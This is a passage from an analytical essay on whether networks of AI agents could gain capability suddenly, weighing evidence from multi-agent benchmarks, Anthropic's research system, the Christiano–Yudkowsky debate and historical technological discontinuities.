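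Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on general assistant tasks that require web search and other tools (GAIA), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and repairs to real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified). They compared it with four other agent programs using the same underlying models. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed across the three tests. Under "three attempts", a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The three-attempt averages are calculated from the paper's scores for each test.

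| Underlying model | AOrchestra, one attempt | Best rival, one attempt | AOrchestra, three attempts | Best rival, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6 | 49.5 | 76.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 67.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 |

(The paper's headline figure for Gemini 3 Flash, a relative improvement of 16.28%, is hard to reconcile with these averages, which imply about 45%.)

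The result with Gemini 3 Flash is the best example here of a large gain from new orchestration. The model stayed the same, and AOrchestra beat the best rival by about 14 to 19 points on each of the three kinds of task, as we would expect if new orchestration can cause sudden growth. With DeepSeek V3.2, however, the same orchestrator gained less than four points, and it did worse than the best rival on software repairs, scoring 76% against 84%. An orchestrator's value seems to depend heavily on the model that runs it.

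AOrchestra's advantage also shrinks when every system has three attempts, from 22 points to about nine with Gemini and from four to one with DeepSeek. Simpler agents could already do many of these tasks some of the time, and AOrchestra did them more reliably, which fits the idea of unused ability. But where a reliable check exists, running an ordinary agent three times and picking the right result might achieve much of the same gain, and it is a much simpler change. The table also can't isolate the effect of orchestration, because the rival systems are complete programs with their own prompts and working methods, and the scores don't adjust for computation.

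AOrchestra's orchestrator can also learn. Ruan and colleagues trained one on examples of good delegation, which raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points. They also had a second model read the records of past runs and rewrite the orchestrator's instructions, which added three points and cut the average cost by 18.5% without retraining anything. The second kind of improvement is only a page of text, so a developer could send it to every user the same afternoon.

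### Automated search for new designs

Tomašev and colleagues mention that a new orchestrator might arrive by "a more automated route". Hu, Lu and Clune opened this line of research in 2024 with *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. Their method represents agent designs as programs, so a language model can write new ones, test them on sample tasks and build on those that do well. A successor, AFlow, represents each workflow as code and uses Monte Carlo tree search to try variations, spending more effort on the promising ones. EvoAgent uses an evolutionary process to change and select designs. More recently, researchers have trained language models to write a suitable multi-agent design on request.

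Dang and colleagues included two of these methods, AFlow and EvoAgent, in their comparison. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 0.578 alone, 0.690 with AFlow's designs and 0.499 with EvoAgent's. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher with AFlow's designs and lower with EvoAgent's than it did alone.

AFlow's gain was also narrow. Its score on the arithmetic test rose from 0.135 to 0.540, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the total improvement. The software-writing score rose by four points and the sentence-writing score by one, while the multiple-choice score fell slightly. An orchestrator that fixes one weakness may greatly improve results on the tasks affected by it and do almost nothing for the rest. AOrchestra supports the premise that a new design helps with many tasks at once better than AFlow does.

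If automated search became reliable, it could speed up growth through orchestration considerably, because people would no longer have to invent each design. The growth might be gradual, since a search that tries thousands of designs usually finds a series of slightly better ones. But it could be sudden if the search ran in private for weeks and the resulting design then replaced a network's orchestrator in one step.

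### How quickly a new orchestrator could spread

A new orchestrator helps only networks it can connect to. If each pairing of 50 agents and 200 tools needed its own connecting software, developers would have to write 10,000 connections. If the agents and tools all follow one standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, each needs only one adapter, or 250 in total. The Agent2Agent protocol does the same for messages between agents. An orchestrator that follows both standards could start assigning work to thousands of existing agents as soon as its developer released it.

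Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme case "hyper-adoption", and warn that the network could then outgrow its safeguards.

The spread of electricity and information technology is a precedent for slower growth. Businesses first had to spend heavily on reorganisation and new equipment, and measured productivity fell for a while before it rose far above its old level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Factory owners, for instance, at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. A firm that adopts a collective of agents has to make similar changes, such as deciding which data the agents may see, who is responsible for their mistakes, and what its employees should do instead.

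These two accounts mostly concern different things, a network's abilities and its effect on the economy. Within a day, a software update can increase the number of tasks a network can complete, while the economic effect takes years. For safety, ability matters more, since a dangerous ability is a problem as soon as someone can use it. But a network that grows only when firms join it would also gain members slowly, which is why Tomašev and colleagues expect that high costs of deploying agents would delay the emergence of general intelligence.

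Ease of copying doesn't produce a jump by itself, a point AI Impacts makes about software in general. A new audio player can reach millions of machines very cheaply, but on each machine it replaces one that was only slightly worse. People also switch slowly because they already have something adequate. Copying can make a jump larger, but only if there is already a big improvement to copy.

A recent case is /swarm, a command that Google added to its coding software Antigravity in late 2026 and still marks as a preview. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, it starts a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. In the terms of Kim and colleagues' comparison, the message board makes the system at least partly decentralised. Users could get all of this at once by typing one command, without assembling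 agents or writing coordination rules themselves.

So a company can now deliver new orchestration to a large number of people in a single update. How much it improved their work would be hard to determine from usage data, because Google announced the command together with a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and anyone who saw better results after the update could not easily tell which was responsible. Google's announcement presents only the swarm as new, but Antigravity also has a separate /teamwork command and subagents that work in parallel. For many users the swarm probably replaced something similar, as in the audio-player example.

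### Coordination as a route to superintelligence

The argument extends beyond human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues list the coordination of many AGI agents as one of four possible routes to artificial superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The other three are more computing power, new AI methods and recursive self-improvement. Several of these routes could operate at the same time.

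They compare the coordination route to human institutions. A modern research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, although its members are no cleverer than other scientists. Collectives of AGI agents might be organised as fully automated corporations, or as markets in which prices and auctions determine who does what.

AI collectives would have some advantages over human ones. A human chief executive can't talk to 100,000 employees, so large firms need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI chief executive could talk to every agent directly. The agents could also be copies of one another with the same goals. Genewein and colleagues think the ability of such a collective might grow in proportion to its size, or faster, given enough computing power to run it.

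This is a possibility, not a forecast. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from combining people who know different things. Copies of one language model can clearly work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far they can combine different knowledge, even with different instructions. They also expect that a collective with a fixed budget will eventually lose more to communication as it grows.

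Checking may be the harder limit, because an orchestrator has to know whether work is good before it can accept it or improve its own methods. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem" in which nobody yet has a fast and general way to judge work that exceeds human ability, and improvement might stall without one. This would affect growth through orchestration more than growth in knowledge that agents can test directly, such as working code. But they also suggest that if individual AI systems stopped improving near human level, collectives of them might still go far beyond it. Orchestration would then be one of the few remaining sources of large gains.

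### Would a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that will already have changed the world a great deal. In 2021 he debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI. They were discussing AI progress in general, but the argument applies directly to orchestrators.

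Christiano's reasoning is partly economic. Useful technology usually takes a lot of work. When an improvement would be very valuable, many people look for it, so one person rarely finds a small idea with huge effects that everyone else has missed. The Wright brothers could get ahead of the world with a small workshop because early aeroplanes were worth little and few people were trying to build them. Orchestration is no longer neglected like that. If a great orchestrator is possible, we should expect a good one a few months earlier and a fairly good one before that.

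The history of AI software gives this view some support. Genewein and colleagues note that the efficiency of AI algorithms has improved about threefold a year or more, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind current language models.

Yudkowsky accepts that a breakthrough nearly always has a precursor, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the first nuclear reactor was a pile of material that could almost sustain one. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. A breakthrough may surprise people who live through it, even though historians can always find the steps that led up to it.

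Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build power stations, whereas engineers do select AI systems for usefulness. He adds that qualities people deliberately work on tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replies that this only explains why AI might differ from evolution, and gives no positive reason to expect a smooth relation between better technology and its effects.

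Christiano's argument about orchestration seems stronger where developers can measure what they want. They compare orchestrators on the same few benchmarks and constantly publish improvements, so a new one rarely lacks competitors. AOrchestra's small lead over its best rival with DeepSeek V3.2 is what he would predict, though its larger lead with Gemini 3 Flash is not. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for work that is worthless unless every part is right. An orchestrator that catches nine errors in ten may still deliver almost no usable results on a very long job, and its developers might not realise how close it is to succeeding. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people are already measuring and selling weaker forms of the abilities that matter most.

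### How often technologies have jumped

Past technological trends give a rough starting estimate of how often sudden growth occurs. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridges to chess programs. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve of the 38, or 32%, contained a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Only ten events produced all of these larger jumps.

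These figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post assumes, the rate is 8%. Either way, jumps account for a minority of progress. In AI Impacts' trends, large and clear jumps contributed about 14% of it.

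The causes of the ten events that Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history* are more informative than their number. Several involve a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but ships remained the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919 because no aeroplane could fly far enough. When one finally did, the record speed rose about fourfold in a single crossing. Nuclear weapons also depended on a threshold, the critical mass, as well as on newly discovered physics. They were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, whereas a thousand years of work on earlier explosives had only raised their power from about half that of TNT to twice.

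An orchestrator could produce a jump as the aeroplane did. It might get steadily better at managing long projects while still being too unreliable to use on one, then overtake existing methods by a wide margin once it became reliable enough. Grace points out that one such jump was predictable. Rockets have to reach a very high speed to cross an ocean at all, so anyone who followed the growth in rocket speeds could have foreseen that the first intercontinental missile would be far faster than any bomber.

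The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, is a closer parallel to agent protocols, since it connected networks that already existed. It brought about 2,000 years' worth of progress in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after roughly a month. A new connection between agents could likewise produce a large jump on one measure and no change on another.

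AI Impacts finds none of the usual arguments for a large jump around the arrival of AGI convincing, but treats the question as open. Its evidence is only loosely relevant to orchestration, because none of its 21 case studies is about a new way of organising work. Two are about AI, but neither chess programs between 1984 and 2018 nor AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, produced a jump of ten years' progress, though much smaller jumps would matter in AI.

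## The case that the underlying model does most of the work

Skills and orchestration may both matter less than the model the agents run on. On this view, a group of agents improves mainly when its developer switches to a better model, and coordination adds less as models improve.

Google's smaller models are a good illustration. Kim and colleagues tried three generations of Gemini Flash on 20 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. A single agent completed 15% of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% with Gemini 3 Flash. The same models also worked in four kinds of team. The best team did 25 points better than a single agent with the oldest model, five points worse with the middle one, and no better with the newest. So about a year of progress in models was worth 65 points to a single agent, while the benefit of teamwork disappeared. (With only 20 tasks, a difference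 of five points is a single task.)

If most growth comes from the underlying model, groups of agents should become more capable as new models are released, regardless of who writes the skills or designs the orchestration. Testing single agents would then show most of what groups can do.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

The main evidence comes from the rest of this experiment. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, whose communication patterns were independent, centralised, decentralised or hybrid. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, adding Gemini 3 Flash later. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine models before they ran the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Each team had three working agents, and the centralised and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator. Every system had the same prompts and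 tools and a matched budget, which averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models. Some of the team scores are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Weakest team | Strongest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding obscure facts on websites | 32 | 21 | 35 |
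| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level analyst | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 35 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 63 | 56 | 66 |

A central orchestrator raised the finance score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 81%, but cut the planning score from 0.568 to 0.282. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents without regard to the task would have brought no overall gain.

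The records of individual runs show why finance and planning differed. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget. On the finance questions, a single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and didn't get far into any of them. A team could search several kinds of source at once and combine the findings.

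Coordination also becomes more expensive as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted this curve to the average number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted trend gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so with a fixed budget, each agent in a larger team can do much less reasoning. The ten-agent figure is extrapolated from small teams, and a better communication pattern might avoid much of the increase.

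### A threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a system's score from its model, its architecture and the task. The part that matters most here is roughly

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent score

where the single-agent score is in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect becomes negative when a single agent does slightly better than average, at about 45% of tasks completed. This makes sense, because a team can't improve much on an agent that already completes 90% of its tasks, but it still has to pay for coordination and can still introduce errors.

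Kim and colleagues checked the threshold on the last two benchmarks they added. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). That figure matches their scores if each case is judged by the best of its four teams. If the average of the four teams is used, the threshold is right in 13 cases. This is still a good result, but part of it may be luck in the single-agent scores. An agent that happens to do well on 20 tasks will probably do worse on a second attempt, with or without teammates, and this alone would make teams look worse where the single agent had scored highly.

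The threshold is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Single agents scored about the same on Finance Agent and BrowseComp-Plus, both well below 45%, yet the strongest team gained 28 points on Finance Agent and three on BrowseComp-Plus. On WorkBench, the strongest team gained about three points, although the single agent scored well above the threshold. Whether a task splits into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as whether it is hard for a single agent.

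The statistical evidence is also weaker than 260 configurations might suggest, because there are only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. After a correction for this, the term that produces the threshold in the formula is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The term for the single-agent score alone is still significant (p = 0.004), and Kim and colleagues treat this as strong support for the threshold. I don't think it is, because that term mostly shows that systems score higher on tasks that are also easy for a single agent. Another term that remains significant after the correction provides better support. It indicates that errors that multiply between agents do more harm where the single agent is already good.

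*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right. A developer can use the threshold to decide whether a team is worth trying, but it doesn't show that every collective will stop being useful once models reach a certain level.

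### How much the model explains

An early version of the preprint covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and found accelerating returns to better models, meaning that each improvement in the model raised scores more than the one before. The acceleration disappeared when the published version added two more benchmarks. A straight line now fits the data just as well, and a model that is one standard deviation more capable scores about 13 percentage points higher. This matters for the question of sudden growth because accelerating returns could have turned steady progress in models into a much faster rise in what collectives can do.

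Measures of coordination also lost most of their predictive value. Kim and colleagues judge their formula by its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores that it predicts for configurations left out of the fitting. In an early version, adding measures such as overhead, the number of messages and the overlap between agents' work raised R² from 0.431 to 0.513. In the 2026 version, adding such measures raises it only from 0.360 to 0.373.

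This is not strong evidence that coordination hardly matters. The researchers gave each measure one value per architecture and used it for every benchmark. Independent teams, for example, have an overhead of 58% on all of them. Such measures can add hardly any information beyond the architecture's name, and in the early version the names alone had raised R² from 0.283 to 0.430. We would also expect a small rise in R² if the same orchestration helps greatly with finance and does great harm in Minecraft.

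The early version also reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but the later version explains that this figure refers to extra work visible in the records of the runs. When errors are measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents.

The effect of the model is also less certain than one might expect. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059) after correction for the similarity of results within a benchmark. One reason may be that the index of model capability poorly predicts how well a model performs as an agent. Its correlation with the models' average single-agent score was only 0.45. When Kim and colleagues replaced the index with that average, R² rose from 0.373 to 0.413, a bigger improvement than the coordination measures had brought.

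They also tested teams in which the orchestrator and the other agents ran on different models. When both models came from the same company, the centralised team did better with the weaker model as orchestrator and the stronger one running the other agents than the other way round. This held for all three companies, though the differences were only two to five points. It suggests that a good model is more useful to a team in the working roles than as orchestrator.

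The experiment has limits that matter for large collectives. The main comparison used teams of at most four agents, and a side test with two Gemini models used up to nine, while one run in 2026 used 10,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind today's. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The budget was only 4,800 tokens, so the experiment can't show what happens on a job that lasts for days, where a single agent would run out of room for everything it has read.

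### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026) made a simpler comparison at Stanford in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Their questions each required several facts in a row, such as which river flows through the birthplace of a certain museum's architect. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends reasoning before it answers.

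The closest equivalent to a single agent was a "sequential" team, in which a planner divides the question into steps, one agent handles each step and passes on its result, and another agent writes the answer. In a "debate" team, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
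|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The first row means little because a limit of 100 tokens leaves almost no room to reason. In the other rows, the single agent does better on average, but its lead over the debate team nearly disappears as the token limit rises. Overall, using a team seems to have brought no improvement over a single agent.

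Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. In the financial-report team, for example, a summary of a filing can't contain more information about the company's revenue than the filing itself. The proof that a single agent can do at least as well is short. Whatever a team can work out from the messages, an agent that sees C can also work out, by first writing the same messages to itself.

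The theorem applies only if the agent makes perfect use of what it sees, and real models often overlook facts in a long text. Tran and Kiela tested the effect of this by damaging the text given to one of the models. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. They also tried adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what an agent encounters in practice, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

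The inequality also assumes that the team starts with the same information as the single agent. In the financial-report team, the agent that searches for market news brings in outside material, so the inequality doesn't apply to that team unless the single agent reads that material too. Tran and Kiela tested only text questions, without tools, and don't claim that the result extends to agents that use them.

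Their results also don't clearly show that teams become less useful as models improve. When they tested several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking, stronger models helped both the single agent and the sequential team. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, the debate team scored three to five points higher than the single agent on the harder set of questions at every limit from 500 tokens upwards. That lead is within the margin of error, and most of it disappeared when the prompt encouraged the single agent to think for longer. The same token limit also didn't give the Gemini systems truly equal budgets. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, the sequential team with Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent.

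### Anthropic's research system

A team's budget is usually much larger than a single agent's, which can make orchestration look better than it is. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, creates other agents to research different parts of the question at the same time, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal test in 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. For example, when asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

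This comparison did not hold compute equal. Anthropic found that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The engineers concluded that teams succeed mostly because they use more tokens on a problem than one agent would.

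This result counts against the idea that clever organisation was responsible, but it gives only limited support to the view that capability comes mostly from the underlying model. Computation accounted for the 80%, and the choice of model was one of two smaller factors. Better evidence comes from comparing model choice and computation directly. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

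The finding about tokens also needs care because it is a correlation within one set of runs. An agent may use more tokens because it has found a promising lead, and the share that tokens explain depends on how much the token budgets varied. More importantly, a single agent may be unable to make good use of four times as many tokens. The lead agent in Anthropic's system has to save its plan elsewhere because the model can hold only 200,000 tokens at once, whereas each new agent starts with an empty memory of the same size. If this added memory is what makes the extra tokens useful, orchestration was necessary for the gain, even though the measured correlation is with token use.

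### The bitter lesson

Even if a well-designed team beats a single agent today, its advantage may not last. Ethan Mollick, who studies how organisations use AI, gives a reason for this in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing.

The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and more general methods that used more computation then outperformed those programs. For example, chess programmers spent decades encoding rules about openings and king safety. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, surpassed their programs.

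Mollick applies this to agents. The developers of Manus, a general-purpose agent, wrote hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to make a to-do list before starting work. OpenAI instead trained ChatGPT agent on results, rewarding a good spreadsheet, for instance, and leaving the model to find its own way of making one. When Mollick asked both for a graph of the best human and computer chess ratings over time, ChatGPT agent used better sources, and its Excel version worked while the one from Manus contained errors. One request proves little, and Mollick doesn't claim to know which agent is better. He argues that they will improve at different rates, because Manus needs more careful design to get better, whereas ChatGPT agent needs only more chips and more examples.

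He extends the argument to human organisations. According to the "garbage can" theory, a company's procedures are largely the result of problems, solutions and decision-makers meeting at random. A firm that wants to automate its work might therefore not need to understand these procedures. It could define a good result and train agents to produce it, leaving them to find their own method. An orchestrator copied from a company's structure would then be a poor investment, because the next model would make it unnecessary.

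Mollick leaves open whether this will happen, since organisations may be too complicated. His argument also depends on recognising a good result, which is easy in chess and often possible for a spreadsheet, but hard for a company strategy whose effects take years to appear. The bitter lesson predicts that developers will stop writing detailed coordination rules by hand and let training find them. It doesn't imply that all structure around a model will disappear. AlphaZero, for example, combined what it had learned with a search procedure that people had designed.

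### Models trained to coordinate

Most models have had little training in working together. In experiments reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence, not coding skill. If she is right, today's comparisons may understate what teams could do if their models had learned to cooperate.

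Some developers now train models to delegate work to other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most openly documented commercial example. Moonshot trained it by reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial-and-error training that Dang and colleagues gave their puppeteer. The model could choose to create another agent, just as it could choose ordinary actions such as using a tool, so it had to learn when to delegate, what to delegate and how many helpers to create.

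A model trained like this might learn to create helpers it doesn't need. To prevent this, Moonshot used a measure called critical steps, which roughly counts the steps that have to happen one after another. If three agents each take ten steps at the same time, the job has ten critical steps rather than 30. Helpers that don't shorten the job don't improve this measure.

Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 agents through 1,500 steps, and that its successor, Kimi K2.6, can direct up to 300 through 4,000. These figures measure the size of the teams, not how much they improve the results. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, saved at least as much time by running them in parallel. Some parallel work is repeated or leaves other agents waiting. A model can therefore learn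 to use many agents without learning to divide the work well.

Learned coordination is hard to classify as either skill or orchestration. It changes how the team splits and assigns its work, which is orchestration, but growth by the orchestration pathway requires the model to stay the same, and here the model changed. It also isn't a skill that an agent can call on, since nobody can copy it out of the model as a file and give it to another model.

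Whether a gain is best credited to the model or to orchestration depends on where the newly trained model runs. The puppeteer was also a trained model, but its gains came from orchestration because the agents it directed never changed. The same is true if a developer uses a new Kimi model only as the orchestrator and keeps the old agents. If the new model runs every agent, the gain may come from better coordination, better work by each agent, or both, and it makes sense to credit it to the model. Testing the new model as a single agent would help separate these causes. If it is no better than the old model alone but much better when leading a team, it has mainly learned orchestration.

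This weakens the bitter lesson as an argument against orchestration. Training may replace hand-written rules, but the resulting model still has to divide work, pass on information and check results. This also means that a single release can give every user both a better model and better orchestration.

### Replies from the other two positions

A supporter of the skill pathway can point out that these experiments hardly test skills. Kim and colleagues deliberately gave every system the same tools, and Tran and Kiela used no tools. SkillsBench varied the skills, and expert-written ones improved each of the three leading agents by far more than the gap between the best and worst of the three without skills. For someone choosing among the best models available at the time, a good set of skills would have mattered more than the choice of model.

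Later models will probably learn the general knowledge in those skills, such as the standard statistical method for floods, but probably not a company's private procedures or how to use a tool that didn't exist when they were trained. Better models may make a library more valuable, since only the strongest of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested benefited from a large public collection. Anthropic gives another example of an improvement that needed no new model. An agent tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time.

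Supporters of orchestration can argue that the average effect of −0.3% is the wrong measure, because no sensible developer would use a team for every task. Picking the best of the five architectures for each of the six benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' experiment gives an average gain of about six percentage points over a single agent, and almost all of it comes from finance. So the right orchestration can be very valuable on some tasks, but the gains are far from general.

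Tran and Kiela's results also show some unused ability. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 33% of the harder questions correctly and the sequential team 29%, but at least one of the two was right on 39%. An orchestrator that could tell which answer to trust would beat both, although it would need two attempts at each question, and the routers discussed earlier show how hard such choices are.

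Comparing systems on equal budgets is the right way to test whether coordination is efficient, but a company with a valuable problem will often pay for 15 times as many tokens if a team of agents can use them. Anthropic's engineers argue that teams become more important once models are intelligent enough. They compare this with human history, in which coordination has made societies vastly more capable, while individual intelligence has changed far less. The comparison is only suggestive, because people differ in what they know much more than copies of one model do.

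The results for newer models are better evidence. Kim and colleagues tested three models on BrowseComp-Plus that were more capable than any in the main experiment. The best team raised the score from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash had gained nothing from teamwork on software repairs, where it already completed 80% of the tasks alone. Their formula predicted that the hybrid team would be best with all three models, but it was best with none, so the formula is a poor guide to how newer models behave in teams.

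This suggests that coordination helps less as a particular task becomes easy, but not necessarily that it helps less as models improve. Once a model can do last year's tasks alone, users give it harder ones, on which a single agent again scores low. Teams may help with these if the work can be divided. Orchestration will continue to produce large gains, however good the models become, if most of the harder tasks resemble the finance questions. If most are instead like crafting in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, nearly all the improvement will come from better models.

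## Whether small additions can produce sudden jumps

In the calculation behind the skill pathway, each skill could complete some tasks by itself, so small additions gave small gains. This stops being true when the additions depend on one another, which can happen when a task needs several skills at once, when agents have to pass work along a chain of contacts, or when a group decides by vote. In simple models of these cases, steady additions can leave a group's results near zero for a long time and then raise them quickly.

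### Tasks that need several skills

Suppose a library holds a fraction f of all the skills that tasks call for, and a certain task needs k of them. The chance that the library holds one needed skill is f, the chance that it holds two is f × f, and so on. The share of such tasks that the collective can complete is therefore

share = f^k

| Share of all skills in the library | Tasks needing 1 skill | 3 skills | 10 skills | 30 skills |
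|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The first half of the library does almost nothing for the ten-skill tasks, while the step from 90% to 99% adds 55 percentage points.

Whether this counts as a jump depends on the time between tests. Suppose the library's share of all skills grows by one percentage point a month. In monthly tests, the score on ten-skill tasks never rises by more than ten points, and each gain is only slightly larger than the one before. In yearly tests, the same collective might score 1%, 6%, 28% and then 100%. At the previous year's rate, the last gain would have taken 3.4 years instead of one, so it is a jump of 2.4 years.

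Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, add time to this model. Each ability has a fixed chance p of being learned in each period, and the learner never forgets it. After t periods, the chance of having all n abilities that a task needs is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 5% a month, this chance reaches one half after 14 months for a task that needs one ability, 53 months for ten and 97 months for a hundred. Going from ten abilities to a hundred less than doubles the wait, so very complicated tasks become possible fairly soon after moderately complicated ones. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive a slower pattern for the training of language models. Once a model is competent at single skills, it needs a tenfold scale-up to be as good at pairs, and another tenfold scale-up for groups of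 four.

Okawa and colleagues also observed the effect in a small image-generating model. They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles in two colours and two sizes, but left out small blue triangles. The model got shape and size right fairly early and colour only near the end. Its measured ability to draw small blue triangles rose suddenly when the researchers multiplied its scores for shape, colour and size, but smoothly when they added them. The delay in learning colour had held up the whole task, much as the lack of a document reader held up the financial-report team.

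The formula f^k makes the rise too steep for most real libraries. It assumes that tasks need skills at random, that developers add skills without noticing which are missing, and that nothing can replace a missing skill. If any eight of a task's ten skills are enough, a library with 80% of all skills completes 68% of the tasks instead of 11%. Developers also tend to fill the most obvious gaps first, which would make the completion rate start rising earlier.

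Long jobs follow the same arithmetic, with steps in place of skills. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of hundred-step jobs without an error, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports a similarly abrupt change in single agents, which went from reliable success to collapse as they had to track more interdependent things. The point of collapse differed between models, so a modest improvement could be enough to take an agent from failing a particular job to doing it reliably.

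### Connections between agents

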